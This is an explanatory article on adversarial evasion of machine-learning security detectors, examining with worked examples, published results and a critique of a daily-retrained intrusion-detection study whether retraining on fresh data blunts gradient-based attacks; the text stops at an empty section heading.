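# Does retraining a deployed classifier on fresh data blunt evasion attacks without adversarial training?

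## Evasion, retraining and adversarial training

Many systems that detect network intrusions, malware and spam are machine-learning classifiers, which learn from labelled examples to sort new inputs into benign and malicious. An evasion attack changes a malicious input so that an already trained classifier labels it benign. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes evasion from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training itself, for example by planting samples in the training data. The best-known defence against evasion is adversarial training, in which the defender generates attacks against a model and trains the model on them.

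Operators also retrain their detectors because traffic, software and email change, and a model fitted to old data makes more and more mistakes on new data. After each update, the attacker faces a model somewhat different from the one they studied. elShehaby and Matrawy (2026) argued in *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, based on a test of a detector retrained every day, that this routine can weaken evasion attacks even if the training data never includes generated attacks. This would be useful because adversarial training takes a lot of computation and often reduces accuracy somewhat. Whether the effect is real depends heavily on what the attacker knows and which version of the model that knowledge covers.

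### One flow through a detector

Suppose an attacker controls one machine in a company network and wants to guess the password of a nearby server. *What is the Problem Space?* (Verkerken, D’hooge et al., 2026) describes the steps that lead from there to an alert. The attacker types a command, which is the only step they control. The machine then sends packets, and a router forwards them to the detection system. There, an extractor condenses each connection into a flow record, a row of numbers such as bytes sent, bytes received and packets in each direction. The classifier uses this row to label the connection benign or malicious.

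Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, write feature extraction as a function φ that turns a real object z into a vector of features, x = φ(z). The classifier computes a score for each class from x and picks the class with the highest score. With only two classes, it can instead compare one score with a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms.

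As an example, a hypothetical detector scores each flow as 2p − d, where p is the number of packets and d is the duration, both in standard deviations from normal traffic. The score is high for flows that send many packets in a short time, and the detector raises an alert when the score is above 2. The password-guessing flow has p = 3 and d = 3, so it scores 3 and triggers an alert. If the attacker reduces p to 2.5 and increases d to 3.5, the score drops to 5 − 3.5 = 1.5 and the flow passes as benign, though the attacker is still guessing passwords.

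Real detectors can fail against much cruder changes. Verkerken and colleagues trained five kinds of classifier on CICIDS18, a public benchmark of labelled traffic, using attack flows from a password-guessing tool with its "persistent" option set to 1. All five had a detection rate of 1.000 on such flows. When the researchers set the option to 0, a change of one character in the command, all five fell to 0.000. On the older CICIDS17 benchmark, two models fell to zero and two others to 22% and 49%, but one still caught 98.6%. The altered flows in both tests came from a network simulator, which might account for part of the drop. A repeat on a real home network with more than 35 devices makes that less likely, because four of the five models trained on setting 1 caught nothing at setting 0. When the models were trained on setting 0 instead, two of the five had no drop in detection when the attacker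 switched to 1.

Researchers score such attacks in two main ways. The attack success rate is the share of malicious inputs that the detector caught before the attacker changed them but misses afterward. Robustness is the share of malicious inputs that the detector still catches under a stated attack. The attack has to be stated because a detector that is robust to one attack can fail completely against another.

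### What the attacker can change, and what the attacker knows

Taking half a unit off p is a change in feature space, the numbers the model takes as input. A real attacker works in problem space, on the packet, file or email from which the extractor computes those numbers, and often cannot work back from a desired vector to an object that would produce it. Pierazzi and colleagues call this the inverse feature-mapping problem. Padding a packet to raise one feature will shift others too, and some of those shifts may help the detector. The attacker cannot control some features at all, and elShehaby and Matrawy give the example of those that describe the server's replies.

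Pierazzi and colleagues set four conditions for a realistic attack in problem space. It must use only transformations available to the attacker, preserve what the object does, look plausible to a person who inspects it, and survive preprocessing such as the removal of dead code. These conditions make attacks harder but not impossible. The same researchers automatically rewrote Android malware to evade a well-known classifier and a hardened version of it, taking minutes per app. Still, a success rate measured only in feature space may overstate what an attacker could achieve with real packets or files.

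Attackers are also limited by what they know about the system. In NIST's terms, a white-box attacker has full knowledge of it, including the training data and the model's architecture. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the system works inside but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A gray-box attacker is somewhere in between, and might know the features but not the parameters. elShehaby and Matrawy point out that even a black-box attacker may not be able to get answers from an intrusion detector, because the alerts go to the security staff and an outsider never sees them.

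An attacker without access to the target model can train a surrogate. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2017) describes the procedure. The attacker collects data, trains the surrogate on them (with the target's outputs as labels, if those are available), and builds the attack on the surrogate. Such attacks often transfer, meaning that they also succeed against the target. But the attacker needs suitable data, and elShehaby and Matrawy criticise one published attack of this kind for assuming access to half of the target's training set.

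Attacks can also be blind, requiring no knowledge of any version of the model and no feedback from it. For example, an attacker might add between 1 and 100 random bytes to packets. This takes little effort, but it can make the flow easier to detect.

An attacker's knowledge of a model can also become outdated, which the usual white-box and black-box labels don't reflect. Someone who copied the whole detector on Monday has white-box knowledge of Monday's version. If the detector is updated on Tuesday, the copy is only a surrogate for the new version, though probably a very good one.

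### Attacks that follow the gradient

With a model in hand, the attacker can calculate a change instead of guessing one. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, y for the true label, and L(θ, x, y) for the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each feature, the direction and rate at which a small change raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every feature by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

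x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

For a linear detector, this single step is the worst possible change within a limit of ε per feature. Goodfellow and colleagues show that with n features and an average weight of size m, it moves the score by ε·m·n, so changes too small to notice individually can add up to a large shift when there are many features. The invented detector above has weights of size 2 and 1, so with ε = 0.5 its score moves by 0.5 × (2 + 1) = 1.5. The attacker's change to the password-guessing flow was an example of FGSM.

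Neural networks are not linear, and a single large step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps of size α and after each one pulls the result back into the permitted region:

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

Here Π projects back to the nearest permitted input. In the usual setting, an input is permitted if no feature is more than ε from its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran PGD from many random starting points and conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) describes the closely related basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps and clips each value to within ε of the original. According to the survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer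 vision* (2021), Mądry and colleagues regard BIM as a form of PGD in which the clipping is the projection.

Both formulas contain θ. An attack computed this way is an attack on one particular set of parameters, and retraining changes the parameters.

### Drift and the ways to update a model

Concept drift is change over time in the data, or in the relation between inputs and labels. For example, a company's normal traffic looks different after it moves its files to a cloud service, and last year's signs of intrusion disappear when a criminal group switches tools. Some drift is almost certain in security because attackers deliberately change their methods.

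Operators respond by updating the model, either on a schedule or when a monitor detects drift. They can retrain on everything collected so far, which keeps old knowledge but takes more compute as the data grows and lets old data outweigh new. They can train only on a recent window, say the last three months, but the model will then lose whatever has not occurred lately. They can also fine-tune, which means continuing to train from the current parameters on the new data alone. Fine-tuning is quick but risks catastrophic forgetting, where a model loses old skills as it learns new ones. Replay reduces that risk by mixing a sample of old data into each update. The choice affects how much the new model differs from the old one, and so how outdated an attacker's copy becomes.

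### Three practices that share the name "retraining"

Security writers use "retraining" to mean at least three different things, and treating evidence about one as evidence about another causes much confusion.

Fresh-data retraining updates the model on recently collected data without adding generated attacks. It is ordinary training on a newer dataset. The objective is still to find the θ that minimises the average loss over the data, with no term that represents an attacker.

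Retraining on caught attacks uses recent data that include real evasions, which analysts or other tools later found and labelled correctly. However, those evasions targeted earlier versions of the model. elShehaby and Matrawy mention a hybrid scheme, Adaptive Continuous Adversarial Training, which feeds newly detected attacks into ongoing adversarial training.

Adversarial training has the defender generate the attacks, and generate them against the very model in training. Mądry and colleagues state its objective in one line:

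min over θ of E[ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

S is the set of changes the attacker may make, and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum represents the attacker's search for the worst permitted change δ to each input, and the outer minimum represents the defender's choice of parameters θ that keep the resulting loss small. The worst change depends on θ, so it has to be found again as θ changes. Goodfellow and colleagues did this with FGSM, continually generating new attacks against the current model.

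Goodfellow and colleagues describe the inputs used in adversarial training as unlikely to occur naturally, which is a reason to doubt that fresh data can replace them. In their tests on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM images. Two networks trained on images with random noise no larger than the attack's changes misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%. Random noise differs from a month of new traffic, but the result shows that extra variety in the training data does not necessarily protect a model against worst-case inputs.

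### Attack version against model version

Any test of evasion under retraining involves the version of the model the attacker built the attack on and the version it is used against. The results belong in a table with a row for each version attacks were built on and a column for each version they are used against. Cells on the diagonal hold current attacks, built on the version they are used against or on a good copy of it. Cells where the attack was built on an older version hold outdated attacks. Cells where it was built on a newer version matter mainly for customers who are slow to install updates. Blind attacks have no row because they weren't built on any version.

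The invented detector shows what can go wrong when a test covers only part of the table. Suppose that new data contain many legitimate bulk transfers, so that a burst of packets no longer looks suspicious while long connections do. The retrained detector scores flows by 2d − p, with the same threshold of 2. (A real update would hardly swing this far; the exaggeration keeps the sums short.) The unaltered flow, with p = 3 and d = 3, still scores 3 on both versions, so both catch it. An attacker limited to changes of 0.5 per feature gets these scores:

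| Attack built on | Score on the old detector | Score on the retrained detector |
|---|---|---|
| Old detector (p = 2.5, d = 3.5) | 1.5, missed | 4.5, caught |
| Retrained detector (p = 3.5, d = 2.5) | 4.5, caught | 1.5, missed |

The diagonal shows no improvement from retraining, since an attacker who knows the retrained detector can evade it with a change of exactly the same size as before. Testing only the outdated attack, as in the top row, would make retraining look like a complete fix, because the old detector misses the flow and the retrained one catches it by a wide margin. The bottom row also contains a negative flip, an input that the old model classified correctly and the updated model gets wrong.

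Goodfellow and colleagues reported results for all four cells for adversarial training on the digits. Their figures are error rates on FGSM images, a slightly different measure from the attack success rate. The 89.4% was measured on a network of the same kind as the one they then trained adversarially.

| FGSM images built on | Error of the ordinary model | Error of the adversarially trained model |
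|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 89.4% | 19.6% |
| Adversarially trained model | 40.9% | 17.9% |

In the top row, error falls steeply from the old model to the new one, as in the invented case. This defence differs in the bottom right cell, where error stays low for attacks built on the defended model itself. From the top row alone, a reader could not distinguish it from a defence that does nothing against those attacks.

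Even a diagonal cell can overstate robustness if the attack in it is weak. The outdated images fooled the defended network 19.6% of the time and the current ones 17.9%, although both kinds stayed within the same ε. The best attack within that limit must succeed at least as often as the outdated one, so FGSM was not finding it. Mądry and colleagues, who trained and tested with the stronger PGD, report a gap in the expected direction. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, their defended network was 64% accurate against attacks transferred from other models and 46% accurate against the strongest attacks computed on the network itself.

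## Why an attack built on the old model may fail on the new one

In the invented two-feature detector, retraining reversed the signs of both weights, so the old attack raised the score instead of lowering it. Ordinary updates change a model far less. After one of these, the old attack's success depends on how far the weights moved and how far below the detection threshold the attacker had pushed the score.

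### A linear detector with fifty features

Take a larger version of that detector, with n features instead of two. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines, two common kinds of classifier, also compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. An attacker who knows the weights w₁, …, wₙ can apply FGSM by lowering every feature with a positive weight by ε and raising every feature with a negative weight by ε. Each feature then takes ε|wᵢ| off the score, and the whole attack takes off

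ε · Σ|wᵢ|

Now the operator retrains, the weights become w′₁, …, w′ₙ, and the attacker sends the same altered input. Its features have moved in the directions that suited the old weights, so the new score falls by

ε · Σ sign(wᵢ) · w′ᵢ

A feature whose weight kept its sign still helps the attacker, while one whose weight changed sign now adds to the score.

Suppose there are 50 weights, each +1 or −1, and ε is 0.1. The attack lowers the old score by 5.0. If retraining reverses the signs of k weights and leaves their sizes unchanged, 50 − k features still lower the new score and k features raise it, each by 0.1. The net drop is 0.1 × (50 − 2k).

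| Signs reversed (k) | Drop in the new score, ε = 0.1 | Drop in the new score, ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 3.8 | 7.6 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose a malicious flow scores 4.0 above the threshold on both versions before the attack, and the old detector misses it afterward. If six weights have reversed sign in the new detector, the attack lowers the score by 3.8, which leaves the flow just above the threshold, so the new detector catches it. To catch a flow that starts only 2.0 above the threshold, the new detector needs 16 reversals, almost a third of all the weights. If the attacker doubles ε, the drop with six reversals is 7.6, and both flows evade the new detector. An update that stops attacks that barely crossed the threshold may therefore do nothing to attacks that crossed it by a wide margin, provided the attacker can make the bigger change without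 breaking the connection or the file.

A current attack still lowers the score by 5.0, whatever k is, because the weights are as large as before.

Assuming equal weights also overstates how much protection the update would usually give. The weights closest to zero change sign most easily, but they contribute least to the attack. If 25 of the weights have size 1.8 and the other 25 have size 0.2, the original drop is again 5.0. Reversing the signs of all 25 small weights reduces the drop only to 4.0, whereas reversing 25 equal weights would cancel the attack.

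Retraining can also help by raising the score of the unaltered malicious flow. If fresh examples of password guessing lead the detector to score such a flow 6.0 above the threshold instead of 4.0, an attack that lowers the score by 5.0 no longer evades detection, whether it was built on the old model or the new one. This gain comes from a better fit to the malicious class, so an update that fits the class worse would lower the score and make evasion easier.

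### From weights to gradients

A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but near any given input its gradient plays the same role. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived a version of the calculation that covers both kinds of model. They treat the loss near the input as a straight line and let the attacker move the input a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient. With the old model as the surrogate, the new model's loss rises by about

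ε · ‖g′‖ · cos(g, g′)

Here g and g′ are the gradients of the old and new models at the unaltered input, and ‖g′‖ is the length of g′. The cosine measures gradient alignment. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. In the fifty-feature example, it equals 1 − 2k/50 after k reversals. Six reversals give a cosine of 0.76, and 0.76 × 5.0 gives the same drop of 3.8.

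Poorer alignment weakens only outdated attacks, since a current attack built on an exact copy is perfectly aligned, with a cosine of 1. A shorter gradient weakens both outdated and current attacks. Demontis and colleagues found that stronger regularisation, a penalty that keeps a model simple, shortens the gradient and makes a model less vulnerable than a more complex one of the same type. So if a retrained detector does better against current attacks, it is worth checking whether its regularisation changed before crediting the fresh data.

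The experiments testing this theory used handwritten 8s and 9s, with 5,900 images for the target models and 5,900 different images for the surrogates. The more closely a surrogate's gradients aligned with the target's, the closer a transferred attack came to doing as much damage as a direct one. Simple surrogates worked about as well with only a fifth of the data. Using separate images for the two sets of models resembles retraining on fresh data when the data distribution hasn't changed. Attacks still transferred, which suggests that such retraining would give a defender little protection.

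The same pattern appeared with Android malware. The classifiers used 5,000 yes-or-no features, and the attacker could add up to 30 features to an app but remove none. Random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees, resisted these attacks much better than those on the digits. Demontis and colleagues explain that a few added features are unlikely to affect every tree. The attacks changed feature values, not actual apps, so the results don't show that someone could build all of those apps.

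The straight-line approximation gets worse as the change grows, and an attack that takes many steps can follow bends that exist only in the old model. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports a sign of this in image networks, including two copies of one design with different starting weights. One iterative attack fooled the network it was built on more than 99% of the time, while FGSM did so least often of the attacks compared. The results suggested that attacks that are better at fooling their own model may transfer less well to other models.

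Attacks that make the smallest change needed to fool a model are especially likely to fail on another version of it. In *Closer Look at the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Waseda, Nishikawa and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers for 100 epochs (passes through the training data) and saved earlier versions. Two attacks that search for the smallest successful change were built on the final model and failed even on the version from epoch 80. FGSM-style and PGD attacks, which were allowed a fixed amount of change, transferred more to earlier versions of the same model than to unrelated designs. These attacks went from a newer version to an older one, the reverse of a normal update, but they illustrate how much it helps an attack to change the input by more than the minimum.

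### Why retrained models share weaknesses

Models trained on similar data tend to learn similar rules. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018) shows that two logistic regressions trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s have similar weights. Attacks on the two models will therefore be similar too.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models often rely on the same real patterns in the data. Let f(x) be a feature and y the correct label, written as +1 or −1. The feature is useful if it correlates with the label, so that the average of y · f(x) is above zero. It is robust if the average stays above zero after an attacker has made the worst permitted change to every input. A useful feature that is not robust helps with ordinary inputs, but a small change can make it point to the wrong class. Ordinary training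 does not discourage models from using such features, because it rewards anything that predicts the label.

Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each small photograph in CIFAR10 so that a standard network put it in a chosen wrong class, then labelled it with that class. To a person, the resulting photographs look mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on them classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly when the wrong classes were random, and 43.7% when each class had its own fixed wrong class. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original photographs gave 95.3%. The alterations must therefore have contained real information about the classes. The researchers also compared five network designs and found that those that learned more from the mislabelled photographs were more vulnerable to attacks transferred from the original network.

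If the same holds for detectors, a model retrained on fresh data will relearn its old fragile features for as long as they predict the label. The password-guessing tool that Verkerken and colleagues tested may be an example. Adding more training flows with the tool's option at the old setting would presumably strengthen whatever pattern the models had relied on. Drift helps against an outdated attack when it breaks such a pattern or makes the model rely on it less.

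This cannot be the whole explanation. Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Preetum Nakkiran, who built attacks that deliberately do not transfer, and a network cannot learn a good classifier from those. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) estimates that successful attacks fill a space of about 25 dimensions and that two models share a significant part of it. An update may therefore block one direction of attack but leave many others open. The paper also reports simple cases in which attacks do not transfer at all, so shared weaknesses are common but not inevitable.

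Even very similar models can use the shared features differently. In an example from Waseda and colleagues, an altered photograph of a cat contains faint patterns typical of dogs and others typical of frogs, and one network classifies it as a dog while another classifies it as a frog. Most transferred attacks in their tests produced the same wrong answer on both models. But for one single-step attack, about 20% produced a different wrong answer, even though the two networks had the same design and starting weights. This doesn't protect a detector with only two classes, because "benign" is the only wrong answer for a malicious flow. It might help a detector that also identifies the type of attack, because a flow disguised as benign for the old model could be assigned to another attack category by the new one and still raise an alert.

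### What changes at an update

A new random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data, is enough to produce a different model. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) examines a defence in which the operator publishes one model and runs a copy retrained from another seed. On 1,130 samples, attacks built on a model with a different seed transferred less well but remained effective. The attacks improved when the attacker trained additional models and attacked several at once.

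Waseda and colleagues measured a similar gain on 5,000 photographs. Attacks built on one network fooled both that network and an unseen one in 676 cases. Building them on two networks raised this to 1,058, but the attacks failed against the first network 1,988 times instead of 414. An attacker who had kept several past versions of a detector could presumably combine them in the same way.

Retraining with a new random seed reduces attack transfer even when the data stay the same. A test of fresh-data retraining therefore needs a control model retrained on the old data with a new seed. Without this control, an experimenter might credit the new data with an effect that any retraining would have produced.

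Recent measurements of how attacks transfer between versions of one model come mostly from outside security research. *DIA* (2025) describes small alterations that stop an image generator from editing a picture properly. Alterations built on version 1.4 of the generator Stable Diffusion had less effect on versions 2.0 and 2.1 but still disrupted them considerably. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports that another method lost very little effectiveness between versions 1.4, 1.5 and 2.1, and that results on version 3, which has a different architecture, were inconclusive. Disrupting a generator is a different task from evading a classifier, but these results show that an attack can still work on a new version of a model.

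*Beyond Crash* (2026) covers software updates to self-driving cars and tests visual patches meant to hijack the driving model. The patches were built on one model and tried on another with a somewhat different design, both in its original form and after 15 more epochs of training. They reached 100% on one measure of success and did about as well on another as when the attacker knew the weights. But the data for the extra training came from the same Bench2Drive project as the attacked model, which may have made the two models more alike.

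Many detectors express each feature in standard deviations from normal traffic, and an update may recalculate that scale. If the standard deviation is 40 packets, an attacker who removes 20 packets from a flow lowers p by 0.5. If normal traffic becomes more varied and the standard deviation rises to 80, the same change lowers p by only 0.25. Retraining may cancel this effect by doubling the weight on p. Even if it doesn't, rescaling alone can only reduce or increase the attacker's gain from changing a feature, not turn it into a loss.

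Rescaling can also spoil an experiment. If the researcher saves an attacked flow as values standardised on the old scale and gives them to the new model, they represent a different flow. In a sound test, the researcher keeps the packets, or at least the raw feature values, and processes them again with the new scale.

Removing a feature cancels the effect of the attacker's change to it but does not make that change raise the score, as a reversed sign does. In the fifty-feature example, after the operator removes m features, the attack lowers the score by 0.1 × (50 − m). If the unaltered flow still scores 4.0 above the threshold, the operator has to remove 11 features to catch the attack, compared with reversing six signs. Features that the operator adds can help or hurt the attack, depending on how the attacker's change shifts them. For images, preprocessing also matters. *Is Robustness the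 Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) found that simply resizing altered pictures can greatly reduce transfer.

The same work compared 18 image models in all 306 ordered pairs and found that the direction of transfer mattered. Attacks built on VGG-16 worked well against Inception-v2, but the reverse did not work very well. An operator who replaces VGG-16 with Inception-v2 would therefore gain less protection from attacks built on the old model than one who makes the opposite switch. Attacks on some newer designs hardly transferred outside their own family. Changing the architecture still doesn't guarantee protection. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) compared models that read votes and found none with zero transfer.

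How well an attack transfers to the new model also depends on how the old one was trained. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks built on adversarially trained image models transfer significantly better than attacks built on ordinary ones. A stolen copy of an adversarially trained detector might therefore stay useful to an attacker for longer, though nobody has shown this for malware or network traffic.

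*Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021) covers the longest span of model dates. Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues used PGD to attack four image classifiers of the kind available in 2015 all at once, changing each pixel value by at most 16/255. Before the attack, the four-model group's top five guesses included the correct label for 93% of pictures. Afterward, they included it for none. The researchers then tested later models on the same altered pictures. The figures below count only the top guess.

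| Model and date | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy on pictures altered for 2015 models |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101, December 2015 | 76% | 8% |
| Dual Path Networks-107, July 2017 | 80% | 25% |
| WSL-ResNeXt-101, May 2018 | 85% | 49% |
| SSL-ResNeXt-101, May 2019 | 82% | 26% |
| SWSL-ResNeXt-101, May 2019 | 82% | 44% |
| ResNeSt-101, April 2020 | 79% | 38% |
| ViT-16, October 2020 | 83% | 57% |

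Radiya-Dixit and colleagues call the attack nearly ineffective against later models, which seems too strong. ViT-16 did best and still lost 26 percentage points of accuracy, while ResNeSt-101, from the same year, lost 41. Age explains only part of the pattern. The two models from May 2019 have the same architecture but different training, and one kept 44% accuracy while the other kept 26%. None of the models is a routine retraining of an earlier one, so the table is better evidence about new designs and training methods than about a nightly update.

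### Photographs altered once, models trained later

The same study mainly examines a case where one side has to commit early. Tools called Fawkes and LowKey let people slightly alter their photographs before posting them. A company may later collect these pictures to build a face recognition system, and the alterations are meant to make that system fail on unaltered photographs of the same person. In NIST's terms this is poisoning, because the altered pictures go into the system's reference data. But the alterations are made using surrogate models, as in a transferred evasion attack, so the study is still relevant to whether they work against other models.

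Radiya-Dixit and colleagues used more than 50,000 pictures of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one person posted 70% of their pictures, all altered, and the researchers tested recognition on the unaltered 30%. They averaged the results over 20 people. Against an older model called WebFace, the tools produced error rates of 55% to 77%, compared with 8% for people who had not altered any pictures.

Switching to another model defeated much of this protection, even though none of the replacements had been trained to resist the tools. The first version of Fawkes, from July 2020, substantially raised the error only on WebFace, the surrogate it was built on. The updated version, from April 2021, caused 100% error on its own new surrogate and transferred to several established models, but it failed against MagFace, a face recognition model released in March 2021. LowKey did fool MagFace, but it failed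 against a version of CLIP, OpenAI's general image model, that the researchers had adapted to faces.

These results show that alterations often fail against models unlike their surrogates, and waiting gives the company more such models to choose from. Time itself explains less of the failure than it first appears to. The first version of Fawkes also failed against models older than itself, the second came out a month after MagFace, and LowKey and CLIP appeared in the same month.

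CLIP's resistance did not come from fresh face data either. Before adaptation, CLIP recognised 83% of ordinary faces and had an error rate of 29% under LowKey. Further training on faces raised its accuracy above 95% but removed most of its resistance. The researchers then blended the weights of the original and adapted models, which gave 92% accuracy and an error rate of 16% under LowKey.

In a separate experiment that did use altered images, the researchers ran the tools on pictures of 265 people and trained a version of WebFace to recognise both the altered and the original pictures. They then tested it on people outside that group. None of the tools made their users harder to recognise than anyone else. This method is much closer to retraining on caught attacks than to fresh-data retraining, except that the researchers generated the attacks themselves. It is also easier than full adversarial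 training, because the alterations stay fixed while the model changes. The starting model had already been through adversarial training on other data, so training on the altered pictures may not fully explain the result.

In both experiments the company has the advantage of moving last, because a picture's owner cannot alter the company's copy once it has been collected. When half of a person's pictures were altered with the first version of Fawkes and half with the second, the error rate on the second version's own surrogate model was only 6%, compared with 100% when all the pictures were altered with the second. The company can also keep old pictures and wait for a model that classifies them correctly.

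Evasion usually reverses the order. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues note that this favours the attacker, because the defender has to commit to a model first and the attacker can then respond, for instance by rebuilding the attack after each update. A malicious file already on a disk is more like the posted photograph. If the scanner checks it again after an update, the attacker may have no chance to change it, and the old attack has to work against the new model.

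## A test on an intrusion detector retrained every day

elShehaby and Matrawy tested how well attacks built on one day's version of an intrusion detector work against the versions of the next two days. Most research on evasion, they observe, treats the detector as fixed, although the gradients behind an attack change whenever the operator retrains. They wanted to know whether that alone makes evasion harder. Their first draft, *Adversarial Evasion Attacks Practicality in Networks*, dates from June 2023, and the current version from 31 March 2026.

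### Three detectors over three days

The data came from CSE-CIC-IDS2018, which Verkerken and colleagues call CICIDS18. Its makers staged attacks and recorded the traffic day by day, with 80 features for each flow. elShehaby and Matrawy removed broken features and a few extreme values, standardised the feature values, dropped features that largely duplicated others, and kept the 50 most important features. They balanced the training data by randomly discarding records from the larger class.

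They trained three detectors:

- an artificial neural network (ANN) with two hidden layers of 64 units each
- a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters along the row of features
- a linear support vector machine (SVM)

Each detector used 80% of the selected records for training and validation and the other 20% for testing. To update a detector, the researchers pooled the data from all days so far, shuffled them and trained on a random sample. They pooled the data to prevent catastrophic forgetting. None of the training data contained generated attacks, so the retraining involved no adversarial training. It was milder than retraining only on new data, because part of each sample came from days that the previous model had already covered.

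The researchers generated three attacks, FGSM, PGD and BIM, with the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a public software library. They computed each attack with the gradients of the model from day n and used it against the models of days n, n+1 and n+2, so the attack was current on day n and outdated on the two later days.

### Recall and accuracy

Accuracy is the share of all flows that the detector classifies correctly. Recall is the share of malicious flows it catches. Earlier sections called recall under attack "robustness." Before the attacks, every detector had accuracy of at least 0.997 and recall that rounded to 1.

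| Detector and attack | Recall, day n | Recall, day n+1 | Recall, day n+2 | Accuracy, day n | Accuracy, day n+1 | Accuracy, day n+2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN, FGSM | 0.513 | 0.880 | 0.896 (doubtful) | 0.756 | 0.938 | 0.966 |
| ANN, PGD | 0.501 | 0.896 | 0.861 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.929 |
| ANN, BIM | 0.501 | 0.895 | 0.863 | 0.750 | 0.946 | 0.930 |
| CNN, FGSM | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.842 | 0.957 | 0.989 |
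| CNN, PGD | 0.920 | 0.969 | 0.982 | 0.584 | 0.930 | 0.971 |
| CNN, BIM | 0.939 | 0.969 | 0.987 | 0.688 | 0.932 | 0.979 |
| SVM, each of the three | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.150 | 0.998 | 0.998 |

The ANN gives the clearest evidence that retraining weakens outdated attacks. The share of malicious flows altered with FGSM that it missed fell from 48.7% on day n to 12.0% after one update. For PGD, the share fell from 49.9% to 10.4%. One round of retraining therefore stopped about three quarters of the evasions, but the rest still worked a day later.

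A second update did not reliably help further. The ANN's misses under PGD rose from 10.4% on day n+1 to 13.9% on day n+2, and its misses under BIM rose by almost the same amount. elShehaby and Matrawy attribute this to slight catastrophic forgetting. That is possible, but pooling was supposed to prevent it, and the ANN's accuracy under FGSM went up on the same day. A model that had forgotten part of the malicious class would probably do worse against all three attacks. Chance differences between training runs could also produce a rise of this size, since a new model's gradients may happen to align slightly more closely with the day-n gradients than the previous model's did. The published tables give one figure per cell, with no spread over repeated runs, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

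One row contains an error. For the ANN under FGSM on day n+2, the researchers report a precision of 0.996, meaning that 99.6% of the detector's alarms were correct, and a recall of 0.896. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

These values give 0.943, but the paper reports 0.966. The reported accuracy, also 0.966, doesn't fit a recall of 0.896 either. Both reported 0.966 figures imply a recall near 0.937. The recall for PGD on day n+1 is also 0.896, so the value here may be a copying error. The ANN missed 10.4% of the malicious flows if its recall was 0.896, or about 6.3% if it was 0.937. Either way, it missed fewer than the day before, but the size of the improvement is uncertain.

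### Evasions and false alarms

elShehaby and Matrawy altered the whole test set, including the benign flows. An attack computed from the true label pushes malicious flows towards "benign" and benign flows towards "malicious", so it can lower accuracy in two ways. Only the misses are evasion. A real intruder has no reason to disguise other people's ordinary traffic as an attack, except perhaps to bury the security staff in false alarms, and usually has no means of doing so.

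The published scores can be used to separate missed attacks from false alarms. If the test set holds 500 malicious and 500 benign flows, the CNN's recall of 0.995 under FGSM on day n means that it caught about 498 of the malicious ones. Its precision was 0.762, so those 498 make up 76.2% of its alarms, and about 155 other alarms were false. It therefore classified 345 benign flows correctly, which brings the total to 843 correct answers out of 1,000 and matches the reported accuracy of 0.842 within rounding. An even split also fits the other rows, except the faulty one.

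| Detector and attack | Malicious flows missed, day n | Benign flows flagged, day n | Malicious flows missed, day n+1 | Benign flows flagged, day n+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANN, FGSM | 48.7% | under 0.1% | 12.0% | 0.4% |
| ANN, PGD | 49.9% | under 0.1% | 10.4% | 0.4% |
| CNN, FGSM | 0.5% | 31% | 0.1% | 9% |
| CNN, PGD | 8.0% | 75% | 3.1% | 11% |
| CNN, BIM | 6.1% | 56% | 3.1% | 11% |
| SVM, each of the three | 100% | 70% | 0% | 0.4% |

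The CNN's accuracy under FGSM rose from 0.842 to 0.957 after one update, but nearly all of the gain came from fewer false alarms on altered benign flows. The attack had hidden almost no malicious flows from the CNN on day n, so there was little evasion to reduce. Under PGD, evasion did fall, from 8.0% to 3.1%, but this was a far smaller change than the rise in accuracy from 0.584 to 0.930.

The ANN shows the opposite pattern. It flagged about 0.5% of benign flows before the attack and under 0.1% afterward, although the attack should have made benign flows look more suspicious. The attack on this detector may have pushed every flow towards "benign", whatever its true label. That would still be a fair test of evasion, but the ANN and the CNN would have faced different attacks under the same name. elShehaby and Matrawy note that the models reacted differently and leave the reasons to later research.

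### The SVM's complete recovery

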